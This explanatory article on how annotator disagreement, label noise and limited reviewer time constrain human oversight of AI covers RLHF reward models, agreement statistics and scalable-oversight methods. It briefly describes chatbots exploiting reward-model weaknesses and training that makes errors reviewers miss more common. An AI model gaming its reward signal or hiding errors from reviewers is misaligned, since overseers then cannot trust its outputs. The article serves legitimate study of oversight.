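# How annotator disagreement and label noise limit scalable human oversight of AI

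## What human oversight asks of annotators

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get most of their knowledge from enormous collections of text, but they learn how they should behave partly from people. Developers pay workers, called annotators, to read a model's outputs and record judgments, such as which of two answers is better or whether a claim is true. Each thing an annotator judges is an item, and one annotator's verdict on one item is a label. Developers use labels to train a model, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

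Labels cost money, contain mistakes and contradict one another. A developer with doubtful labels can usually buy more, and some faults will average out, but others will remain however many it buys. Whether more labels would ease a particular limit on human oversight depends on what happens to each label after the annotator submits it. The developer needs to know this to decide whether to spend on more annotators, on different ones, or on changing the task.

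### From one click to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

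Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a screen that annotators used in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models. The annotator chats with the model, sees two candidate replies at the bottom of the screen, and marks a preference on an eight-step scale. The even number of steps rules out a tie. Before training, the developers discard the strength of each preference and keep only which reply the annotator preferred. Developers like these preference comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

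A comparison holds very little information, though. The annotator may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it sounded careful, but the click doesn't record the reason. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

The next step turns clicks into numbers. A reward model is a second model that scores answers. Developers often make one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final layer and attaching a part that outputs a single number. To train it they need a link between scores and clicks, and the usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

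P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises relative to the other answer's. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference d is then 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82, so annotators should choose the Ramaphosa answer in about 82 of 100 comparisons between the two.

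Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. This is 0.20 if the annotator picks Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the annotator picks Zuma. Each label pulls on the gap between the scores in proportion to how unexpected it was, 0.18 for Ramaphosa and 0.82 for Zuma. The reward model already ranks this pair correctly, so a careless click pulls about four and a half times as hard as a careful one, in the wrong direction, and it takes several good labels to offset it.

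Adding ten points to both scores would leave every probability unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, not an absolute measure. A high score means annotators would probably have chosen the answer over the kind of alternative they were shown.

Finally, the reward model takes the annotator's place. The chatbot, which has usually already been trained to imitate answers written by people, now answers many questions. The reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu and colleagues explain that developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting version, since otherwise it may learn to exploit weaknesses of the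 reward model instead of improving. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Either way, a judgment that one person made in a few seconds affects answers that no annotator will read.

### Three annotators and one wrong date

Suppose a developer gives three annotators a variant of the South African item. Answer A gives only the correct name, Cyril Ramaphosa. Answer B also names Ramaphosa but adds a polished paragraph about his career that gives the wrong year for when he took office. The annotators compare the answers on a five-step scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The project lead has looked up the year and recorded "A better".

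Ruth spots the wrong year and means to choose A, but presses "B better" by mistake. Paul doesn't look anything up, finds B impressively thorough, and chooses "B much better". Dina also spots the wrong year, but she thinks the background helps someone asking this question about as much as the error hurts them, so she marks a tie.

The lead's verdict is a reference label, which the developer treats as correct when checking other labels. It may still be wrong, for example if the lead's source had the wrong year. Disagreement means that annotators gave different labels to the same item, and here it has three distinct causes.

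When one annotator makes a random error, others are no more likely to make a mistake on the same item, so random errors tend to cancel out when labels are combined. If every annotator independently picks the wrong answer one time in five, the majority vote of three annotators is wrong about 10% of the time, and that of nine about 2%.

Paul's error is systematic. He will repeat it on the next long, confident answer, and other annotators will make the same mistake. Suppose six annotators in ten share his habit and the rest judge such items correctly. A majority vote of three annotators then gets the item wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote of nine about 73%. The extra labels make the result worse while making it look better supported. Paul's habit is common. Lambert lists length among the known biases in preference data, along with formatting, flattery of the user's stated beliefs, and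 the influence of an answer's opening words.

Dina has arguably made no error. She and the lead have the same facts but weigh them differently. Asking five hundred more people would show how many of them share her view, but someone would still have to decide what the chatbot should do.

Most of these differences are lost once the labels reach the training data. If the developer drops ties and keeps only the winner, Dina's label is discarded, and Ruth's and Paul's become two identical votes for the answer with the mistake in it. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot recover the lost information. An 82% preference for A might come from annotators who all mildly favour A but sometimes choose B, or from two camps, 82% who always choose A and 18% who always choose B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ in their preferences, no finite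 number of two-way comparisons is enough to identify how those preferences are distributed. Rankings of three or more answers are necessary, so in some cases a different kind of label might help where more of the same would not.

### Where else human labels enter

The classic job for annotators is preference comparison, choosing the better of two answers, and they still do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", where adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour. But by 2026 people also supply judgments at several points that don't involve comparing two answers.

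Annotators are sometimes asked to write grading criteria as well as apply them. Contractors for the staffing company Mercor sometimes write the rubrics that developers use to train models and evaluate their responses, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). A bad criterion can turn one annotator's random error into a systematic one, because it spoils every grade that a person or model later gives by following it, whereas misjudging a single answer spoils only one label.

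People also still build the tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

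When a model does the grading, someone has to check its grades. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on 1,642 records of AI systems at work, in which a language model had labeled the types of failure. The model's labels agreed with those of human annotators at a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This check uses the human labels as the standard, so any errors in them make it less reliable.

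Human oversight also involves reading what models actually did. For the alignment assessment in its system card, which looks for behaviour such as lying or cheating on tasks, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts. Experts read hundreds, and models helped to review the rest. OpenAI has people read real users' prompts to improve its models, according to leaked documents that Cox described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026). OpenAI has thousands of contractors. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several had lost their jobs for handing the work to a chatbot, so a developer cannot assume that a human made the judgments it pays for.

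### Why reviewers' time runs short

AI systems can produce more work whenever someone buys more computing power, but the number of people who can judge that work grows much more slowly.

The clearest numbers come from code review, in which a colleague is supposed to read and approve a programmer's change before it goes into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. After ten months, output per developer had nearly doubled. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The share of changes that later had to be undone stayed flat, so the company may have lost little, at least in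 faults that surface quickly. The study covers only one firm, which was unusually keen on AI. But an approval without comment is also a label, and its value depends largely on whether anybody read the code. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume itself pushes developers towards AI review, though the accompanying survey data cannot show which causes which.

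The tasks that reviewers must check are also getting longer. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Newsroom America reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. The November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the update, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve. Checking work usually takes less time than doing it, but a reviewer with one hour to check something that would have taken a colleague most of a week can only check a sample of it.

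Hiring more annotators helps only after a delay, because they have to learn the job. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that newcomers needed one and a half to three months of paid training to label the contents of videos with 90% accuracy. The paper identifies this training as the main obstacle to scaling up oversight and the main reason its first release stopped at about 4,000 videos. Each new generation of models also creates demand for new labels, because, as Lambert notes, preference data work best when annotators judge outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one.

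Programs can do some of annotators' work, such as testing whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, as instructed. But this removes the items with clear answers and leaves annotators with the rest.

### Tasks beyond the annotator's expertise

The problems so far come from a shortage of annotators' time, which money can ease. But annotators may also be unable to judge a result however much time they have. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between tasks that are fuzzy and tasks that are hard to supervise. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may differ about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, hardly anyone misjudges whether a picture shows a bus, even though few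 people could define what makes it show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment of the results is systematically flawed.

That definition puts such tasks on Paul's side, not Ruth's. One of the paper's examples is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A poll of physicists in 1880 would have found high agreement on a false answer, and a larger poll would only have reduced the margin of error. Experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this remedy is available for judging whether an advanced AI system is safe to release, because releasing it may be the experiment that exposes the mistake.

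Training may make the errors that reviewers miss more common. A model that learns from human approval learns to avoid the mistakes its reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones they are least likely to notice. If this is right, a reviewer's success rate at catching mistakes in last year's outputs overstates the success rate on this year's.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Some methods give the annotator an AI assistant, some have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and some have another model do the grading and people check that model. Others divide the judgment among several experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses questions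 that no single expert can answer by using "complementary" labels, which rule out an answer instead of picking one. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease, and with enough such exclusions from different specialists, researchers can estimate how often an AI system's diagnoses are right.

Testing any of these methods requires someone who knows the right answers. The 2022 paper used questions that specialists can answer but that neither ordinary participants nor the AI models of the day could answer reliably alone, with the specialists' answers as reference labels. In its trial, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on two question-answering tests than they did unaided, and better than the assistant did by itself. The design works only as long as specialists can reliably answer questions that the system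 under test cannot. Without such specialists, a developer has little to go on except the labels themselves and the pattern of agreement among annotators.

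## Measuring how reliable the labels are

A developer without reference labels can still give the same items to several annotators and see how often their labels match. This agreement is easy to calculate, but annotators can agree for reasons unrelated to being right. It therefore makes sense to measure agreement first, then check each annotator's labels against their own earlier ones and against known answers.

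### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It depends heavily on how the developer treats ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict on only 44.0% of items. On most of the rest, one annotator called a tie and the other had a preference. Counting those items as agreement raises the figure to 90.0%.

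Chance also inflates raw agreement. Suppose two annotators check 100 chatbot answers for dangerous medical advice. Both flag the same 5, both clear 85, and they split on the other 10, each flagging 5 that the other cleared. Raw agreement is 90%. But each annotator flagged 10 answers and cleared 90. Two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would both flag 1% of answers (0.10 × 0.10) and both clear 81% (0.90 × 0.90), so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, expresses how far the annotators got from chance towards perfect agreement:

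κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

An agreement score of 0.44 is commonly called "moderate", though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. The raw counts are often more useful than the adjective. The two annotators flagged 15 different answers between them, but only 5 of those were flagged by both.

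Cohen's kappa requires two annotators who have labelled the same items, which large projects rarely have. Fleiss' kappa allows more annotators but assumes the same number of labels on every item. Krippendorff's alpha drops that assumption too:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement comes from comparing every pair of labels on the same item, so items with only one label are left out. Expected disagreement comes from comparing labels across the whole pool, regardless of item. On the 100 medical answers, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also give larger disagreements more weight. If the five steps from "A much better" to "B much better" are numbered 1 to 5 and disagreement is the squared difference, the disagreement between the project lead's "A better" and Dina's tie is 1, while the disagreement between the lead's label and Paul's "B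 much better" is 9.

Alpha can be low even with a large crowd. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five ratings per response, and the alpha between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32. Reliability can also vary between questions about the same item. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning.

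### When one label dominates

In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts with doctorates in tax law scored an AI system's summaries of 28 legal issues from Italian tax rulings on scales from 1 to 5. Their scores for the summaries' form matched 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11, nominally worse than chance.

The published averages are consistent with one expert giving a 4 to four summaries, the other giving a 4 to two different ones, and all their other scores being 5. In that case, the experts agree on 22 of 28 summaries, or 79%. But with so many 5s, two people scoring at random in the same proportions would agree on 81%, so kappa is negative. For another score, both experts gave every item a 5, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted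 all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of exactly 0.

These kappas are not evidence of bad annotators, because the samples contained almost nothing to disagree about. For the same reason, the samples cannot show whether the experts would recognise a bad summary. Piccioli and colleagues rely instead on Gwet's AC2, which was 0.98 for the same scores. AC2 and its simpler version, AC1, estimate chance agreement differently from kappa and stay stable when one label dominates. But a high value can also mislead. On the 100 medical answers, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa, although the annotators agreed on only a third of the answers that either of them had flagged.

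A low kappa sometimes reflects a real problem with the labels. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators marked whether an AI assistant's responses leaked private information and whether they omitted something necessary. Raw agreement was similar, at 78.4% for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. *PrivacyAlign* attributes the low kappa for omissions largely to how rarely annotators marked them (16.5% of responses), and adds that the majority label matched its reference labels better than kappa would suggest. Even so, the figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second marked the same response only about a quarter of the time. Developers who care about omissions should report agreement on that label separately and collect more responses that contain omissions.

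### Asking the same person twice

When two people disagree, either may have been careless, or they may have different standards. Having one person judge the same item twice rules out the second explanation, unless their standards changed in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked earlier. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. The agreement rates are imprecise because they come from only 75 pairs, but self-agreement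 this low limits how much agreement to expect between different people, and the unstable choices may not reflect preferences at all.

Swapping the two answers on the second showing makes the test stricter, because someone who favours whichever answer is on the left will contradict themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did this after a long delay and found high consistency.

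Having an annotator label the same item twice doesn't reveal a mistake they make both times. Paul, who preferred the polished answer with the wrong date, would probably prefer it again next week. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) makes the same point about AI graders. A language model reproduced its own labels more reliably than human annotators reproduced theirs, but it may have been repeating the same bias.

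### Items with known answers

To catch labelling mistakes, developers mix in items whose answers they already know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version. The labelling company Scale collected items on which several trusted annotators agreed, mixed them into freelancers' work, and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. At first nobody could tell the test items from the real ones. But training changed the model's outputs while the test items stayed the same, so the test items became recognisable.

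Such items also tend to be easy, because the developer chose ones on which trusted people agreed, so a high score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on hard cases. They can also miss gradual decline. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) traced people's accuracy as each labelled 200 small photographs, with 10 attention checks included. One annotator passed the checks with 8 out of 10, even though their accuracy was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Ten checks are too few to show such a decline, because only about five fall in the second half, and someone whose accuracy drops there from 100% to 80% will miss one of them on average.

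A developer can check for changes in annotators' standards without knowing the correct labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and tracked how often annotators preferred each source. The rates stayed roughly constant, which suggested that the annotators' criteria had not changed over time.

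### What agreement says about accuracy

Known answers cost money to establish, so it is tempting to infer accuracy from agreement. Suppose each comparison has one right answer, each annotator picks it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that annotators are right more often than not, gives

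p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% therefore implies accuracy of about 84%. The agreement rate understates accuracy because two good annotators disagree whenever only one of them makes a mistake.

The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard. If annotators instead know the answer to 46% of items and toss a coin for the other 54%, they agree on all of the easy items and half of the hard ones. Their overall agreement is again 73%, but their accuracy is now also 73%. As long as annotators do at least as well as a coin on every item, and their mistakes on any given item are independent, their accuracy lies between 73% and the figure calculated for equally hard items.

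*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the majority of three labels raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. These figures allow a rough test of how well voting corrects label errors. If annotators had been purely guessing on the hard items, voting would not have helped. If all items had been equally hard and all errors independent, voting would have raised agreement with researchers to about 78%. The result is closer to the second, more optimistic case, but this test cannot detect mistakes that the annotators and researchers shared.

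Shared mistakes distort the accuracy estimate most. Suppose both annotators have Paul's weakness for long, confident answers, and 20% of comparisons trigger it, so that they agree on the wrong answer in all of those. To reach 73% agreement overall, they need to agree on only 66% of the remaining comparisons, which implies about 79% accuracy on those and 63% across the whole set. That is 21 points lower than the simple formula suggests for the same overall agreement.

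When two annotators disagree on a two-way choice that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 27% of items, their average error rate must be at least 13.5%, however the errors arise. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because both annotators may be wrong on any item where they agree.

### Published agreement rates

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports that its researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, about as often as their annotators did. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. The 95% cannot go into the formula above, because people who have discussed an item no longer make independent mistakes.

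*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators who supplied its training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken its screening test. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found only about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowd workers, based on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. Anthropic had selected the workers for their writing quality rather than for agreement. The workers often preferred answers with broken links, and a shared mistake like this would raise agreement among them.

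Agreement also depends on how the task is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall judgment, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. Part of the disagreement on the overall judgment probably came from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

Recent figures cover a similar range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators agreed 78.1% of the time on which response was better, while in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. The tasks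 differ too much for these rates to show whether annotators have become better or worse since 2020.

A model can match an expert's labels more often than experts match each other, so *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* is too pessimistic in treating its 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. If the experts' errors are independent and all items are equally hard, 71.4% agreement means each expert is right about 83% of the time, and a model that was always right would match a single expert's label equally often. Even where no right answer exists, a model that always predicted the majority view would match individual people at least as often as they match one another. James also reports advice against treating agreement as a hard ceiling on performance.

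### Annotators who change as they work

A single agreement rate for a whole project can hide a decline over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' overall agreement was 0.76, measured with a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. That score is conventionally considered excellent, but agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, as people do when they stop thinking about each item.

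Working speed did not explain the decline. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches took longer and coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, so the study cannot separate the effect of the time gap from the effect of fatigue. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from one another, but if they had sat together and talked, that would also produce near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within a minute, and the agreement would then reflect dependence between the labels rather than their quality.

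An annotator's standards can also change between sessions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a rhetorical device in research papers. One annotator labelled two batches on different days and called 5.6% of one group of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so a check for drift within sessions would have missed the change.

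*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) raises the possibility that annotators who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If annotators give a fraction f of labels under this strain, and the strain shifts their probability of preferring a comforting answer by δ, the average probability across all labels shifts by f × δ. For example, if strain affects 20% of labels and the shift is 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce this shift.

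Shared conditions also reduce how much information each extra annotator adds. For equal groups of n annotators whose judgments correlate at ρ within each group, statisticians divide the total number of annotators by a "design effect" of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

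The paper offers no direct evidence that strain has altered preference data, and most of what is publicly known about distress in labelling work concerns content moderation. It does propose a test. If strain alters preferences, they should drift during sessions as annotators see more distressing material, and different annotators should shift at the same time when their conditions change. If the drift disappears after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

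### Why five annotators are a small sample

Even a consistent annotator's labels are not independent, because the same personal strictness affects every item. Suppose five people each label the same 1,000 chatbot answers and on average flag 20% as unsafe. If the 5,000 labels were independent, the standard error of that average (its typical sampling error) would be about 0.6 percentage points. But if the annotators' flag rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 4.5 points (10/√5). Reducing it substantially would require more annotators, because having the same five people label more answers would barely change it.

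Evaluations typically collect three to five labels per item and ignore who gave them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects comparisons between models. They took datasets with many human labels and simulated two models, one that answered as the human annotators did and a worse one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. They did this both as if every item had new annotators and with the same annotators across items.

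An evaluation that ignores which annotators gave which labels can make a difference between two models look statistically significant with too few labels. In one dataset, 123 people each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. A comparison of the two models' accuracy using 5,000 labels gave a p-value of 0.019 when the calculation ignored who had labelled what, and 0.045 when it took this into account. In another dataset, groups of people labelled social media comments in batches of 20. Several measures reached the usual 0.05 threshold with 500 labels when the calculation ignored the batches, but needed 2,500 when it took them into account.

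Pandita and colleagues recommend that developers consider collecting more labels per item, but their results depend on the measure. On the safety conversations, measures that use the full spread of opinion worked best with 40 to 100 labels per item. On the comments, accuracy against the majority label worked best with one label on each of many items. A developer needs to know which annotator gave each label to find out which case applies, and public datasets often omit that information.

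## Telling mistakes from real differences of opinion

Agreement rates show how often annotators differ but not why, and the right response depends on the reason. When Ruth presses the wrong button, the developer should correct her label or let others outvote it. When Dina knows the date is wrong but still thinks the background makes up for it, outvoting her discards an opinion that some users share.

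### Error or information

Many developers treat disagreement as error. They assume that every item has one correct label, that annotators sometimes miss it, and that combining their labels recovers it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe the usual methods: taking the majority label, having annotators discuss an item until they agree on a label, or setting aside the items with the most disagreement as too hard.

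The best argument for this view is that people make mistakes, and oversight requires being able to call a label wrong. If one annotator counts the name "Susan" four times in a document and another counts five, the difference doesn't reflect their values. People also often contradict their own earlier choices, as participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so many differences between two people probably don't reflect settled opinions. And if every label were valid by definition, a developer would have no grounds for overruling Paul, who preferred the answer with the wrong date because he hadn't checked it.

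Others treat disagreement as information. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence described antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another stated that when antibiotics ran short in the Second World War, DDT controlled the insects that carry typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents", because readers can infer a relation between antibiotics and typhus that the sentence never states. The split reflects the sentence's vagueness, so a developer who replaced it with the majority label would train a model to treat a vague sentence as a clear one.

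The strongest evidence that annotator disagreement can reflect real differences of opinion comes from *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), a study of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreements often persisted as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more labels and varied the amount of context. If annotators had been making random mistakes about a single right answer, that answer should have won a clear majority, and if they had lacked information, context should have brought them closer to agreement.

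Persistence rules out random error but not systematic error. A widespread habit like Paul's would produce an equally stable split.

Developers who treat all disagreement as error can remove it without improving the labels. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly detailed guidelines did this by forcing annotators into choices they might not have thought valid. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers whose rules for classifying violence on television produced close agreement among annotators, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call this pursuit of agreement a "consensus trap".

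Kraus and Kroll say that whether disagreement is a mistake or a real difference of opinion depends on the task. Disagreement about a word count is noise, while disagreement about whether a remark is sexist mostly reflects people's backgrounds and beliefs, though such tasks also contain slips. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which kind of disagreement an individual item produces, because one item can mix both kinds of question. The South African item asks annotators to check a date and also to decide how much a wrong date matters.

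### Why annotators disagree about chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of paired chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

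The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task: the request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
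| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: one kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The request to "pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of an unclear task. One model described itself as a database server, while the other produced a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators also disagreed over the length of two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53.

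Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and vague requests rather than from annotators' mistakes, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The last row counts errors in the chatbots' answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, and no row covers annotators who misclicked or didn't read. Two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a researcher reading them afterwards could attribute even Ruth's misclick to style. The shares show what annotators could reasonably have disagreed about, so they probably overstate how often annotators had a real difference of opinion.

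### Labels with no opinion behind them

Both views assume that the annotator has an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have none. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on some political issues the same people gave almost unrelated answers months apart. Many seemed to have no view and to have answered just to be cooperative. The paper calls such answers non-attitudes and distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent, and from artefacts such as misreading the task.

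Their first dataset was PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced one time and evasive the other.

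These proportions describe 44 contradictions that the researchers searched for, not PRISM as a whole. Some of the contradictions may not be mistakes, because PRISM annotators saw answers from more than one model, and a greeting might look dull beside a livelier one but fine beside a broken one. It is unclear how common such contradictions are, because the paper reports conflicting rates. Its main table lists large score differences in 20% of the similar pairs that a single annotator scored, while its appendix gives 55% at the same thresholds.

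The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with borderline cases deliberately overrepresented. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared similar prompts. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. On four pairs where they considered one prompt more harmful, annotators rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

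This test depends on the prompts being equivalent, and a single researcher judged whether they were. On the reactor pair, the average rating also fell by 15 points from one wording to the other, so many annotators may have seen a difference in substance. On a pair about Goldman Sachs, the averages were identical and only 5% of annotators differed by more than 30 points.

### What filtering removes

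In the paper, filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured consistency by comparing the spread of each person's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread of random selections from the same person's ratings, rather than by asking anyone the same question twice. They then split the annotators at the median consistency and simulated panels of five. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

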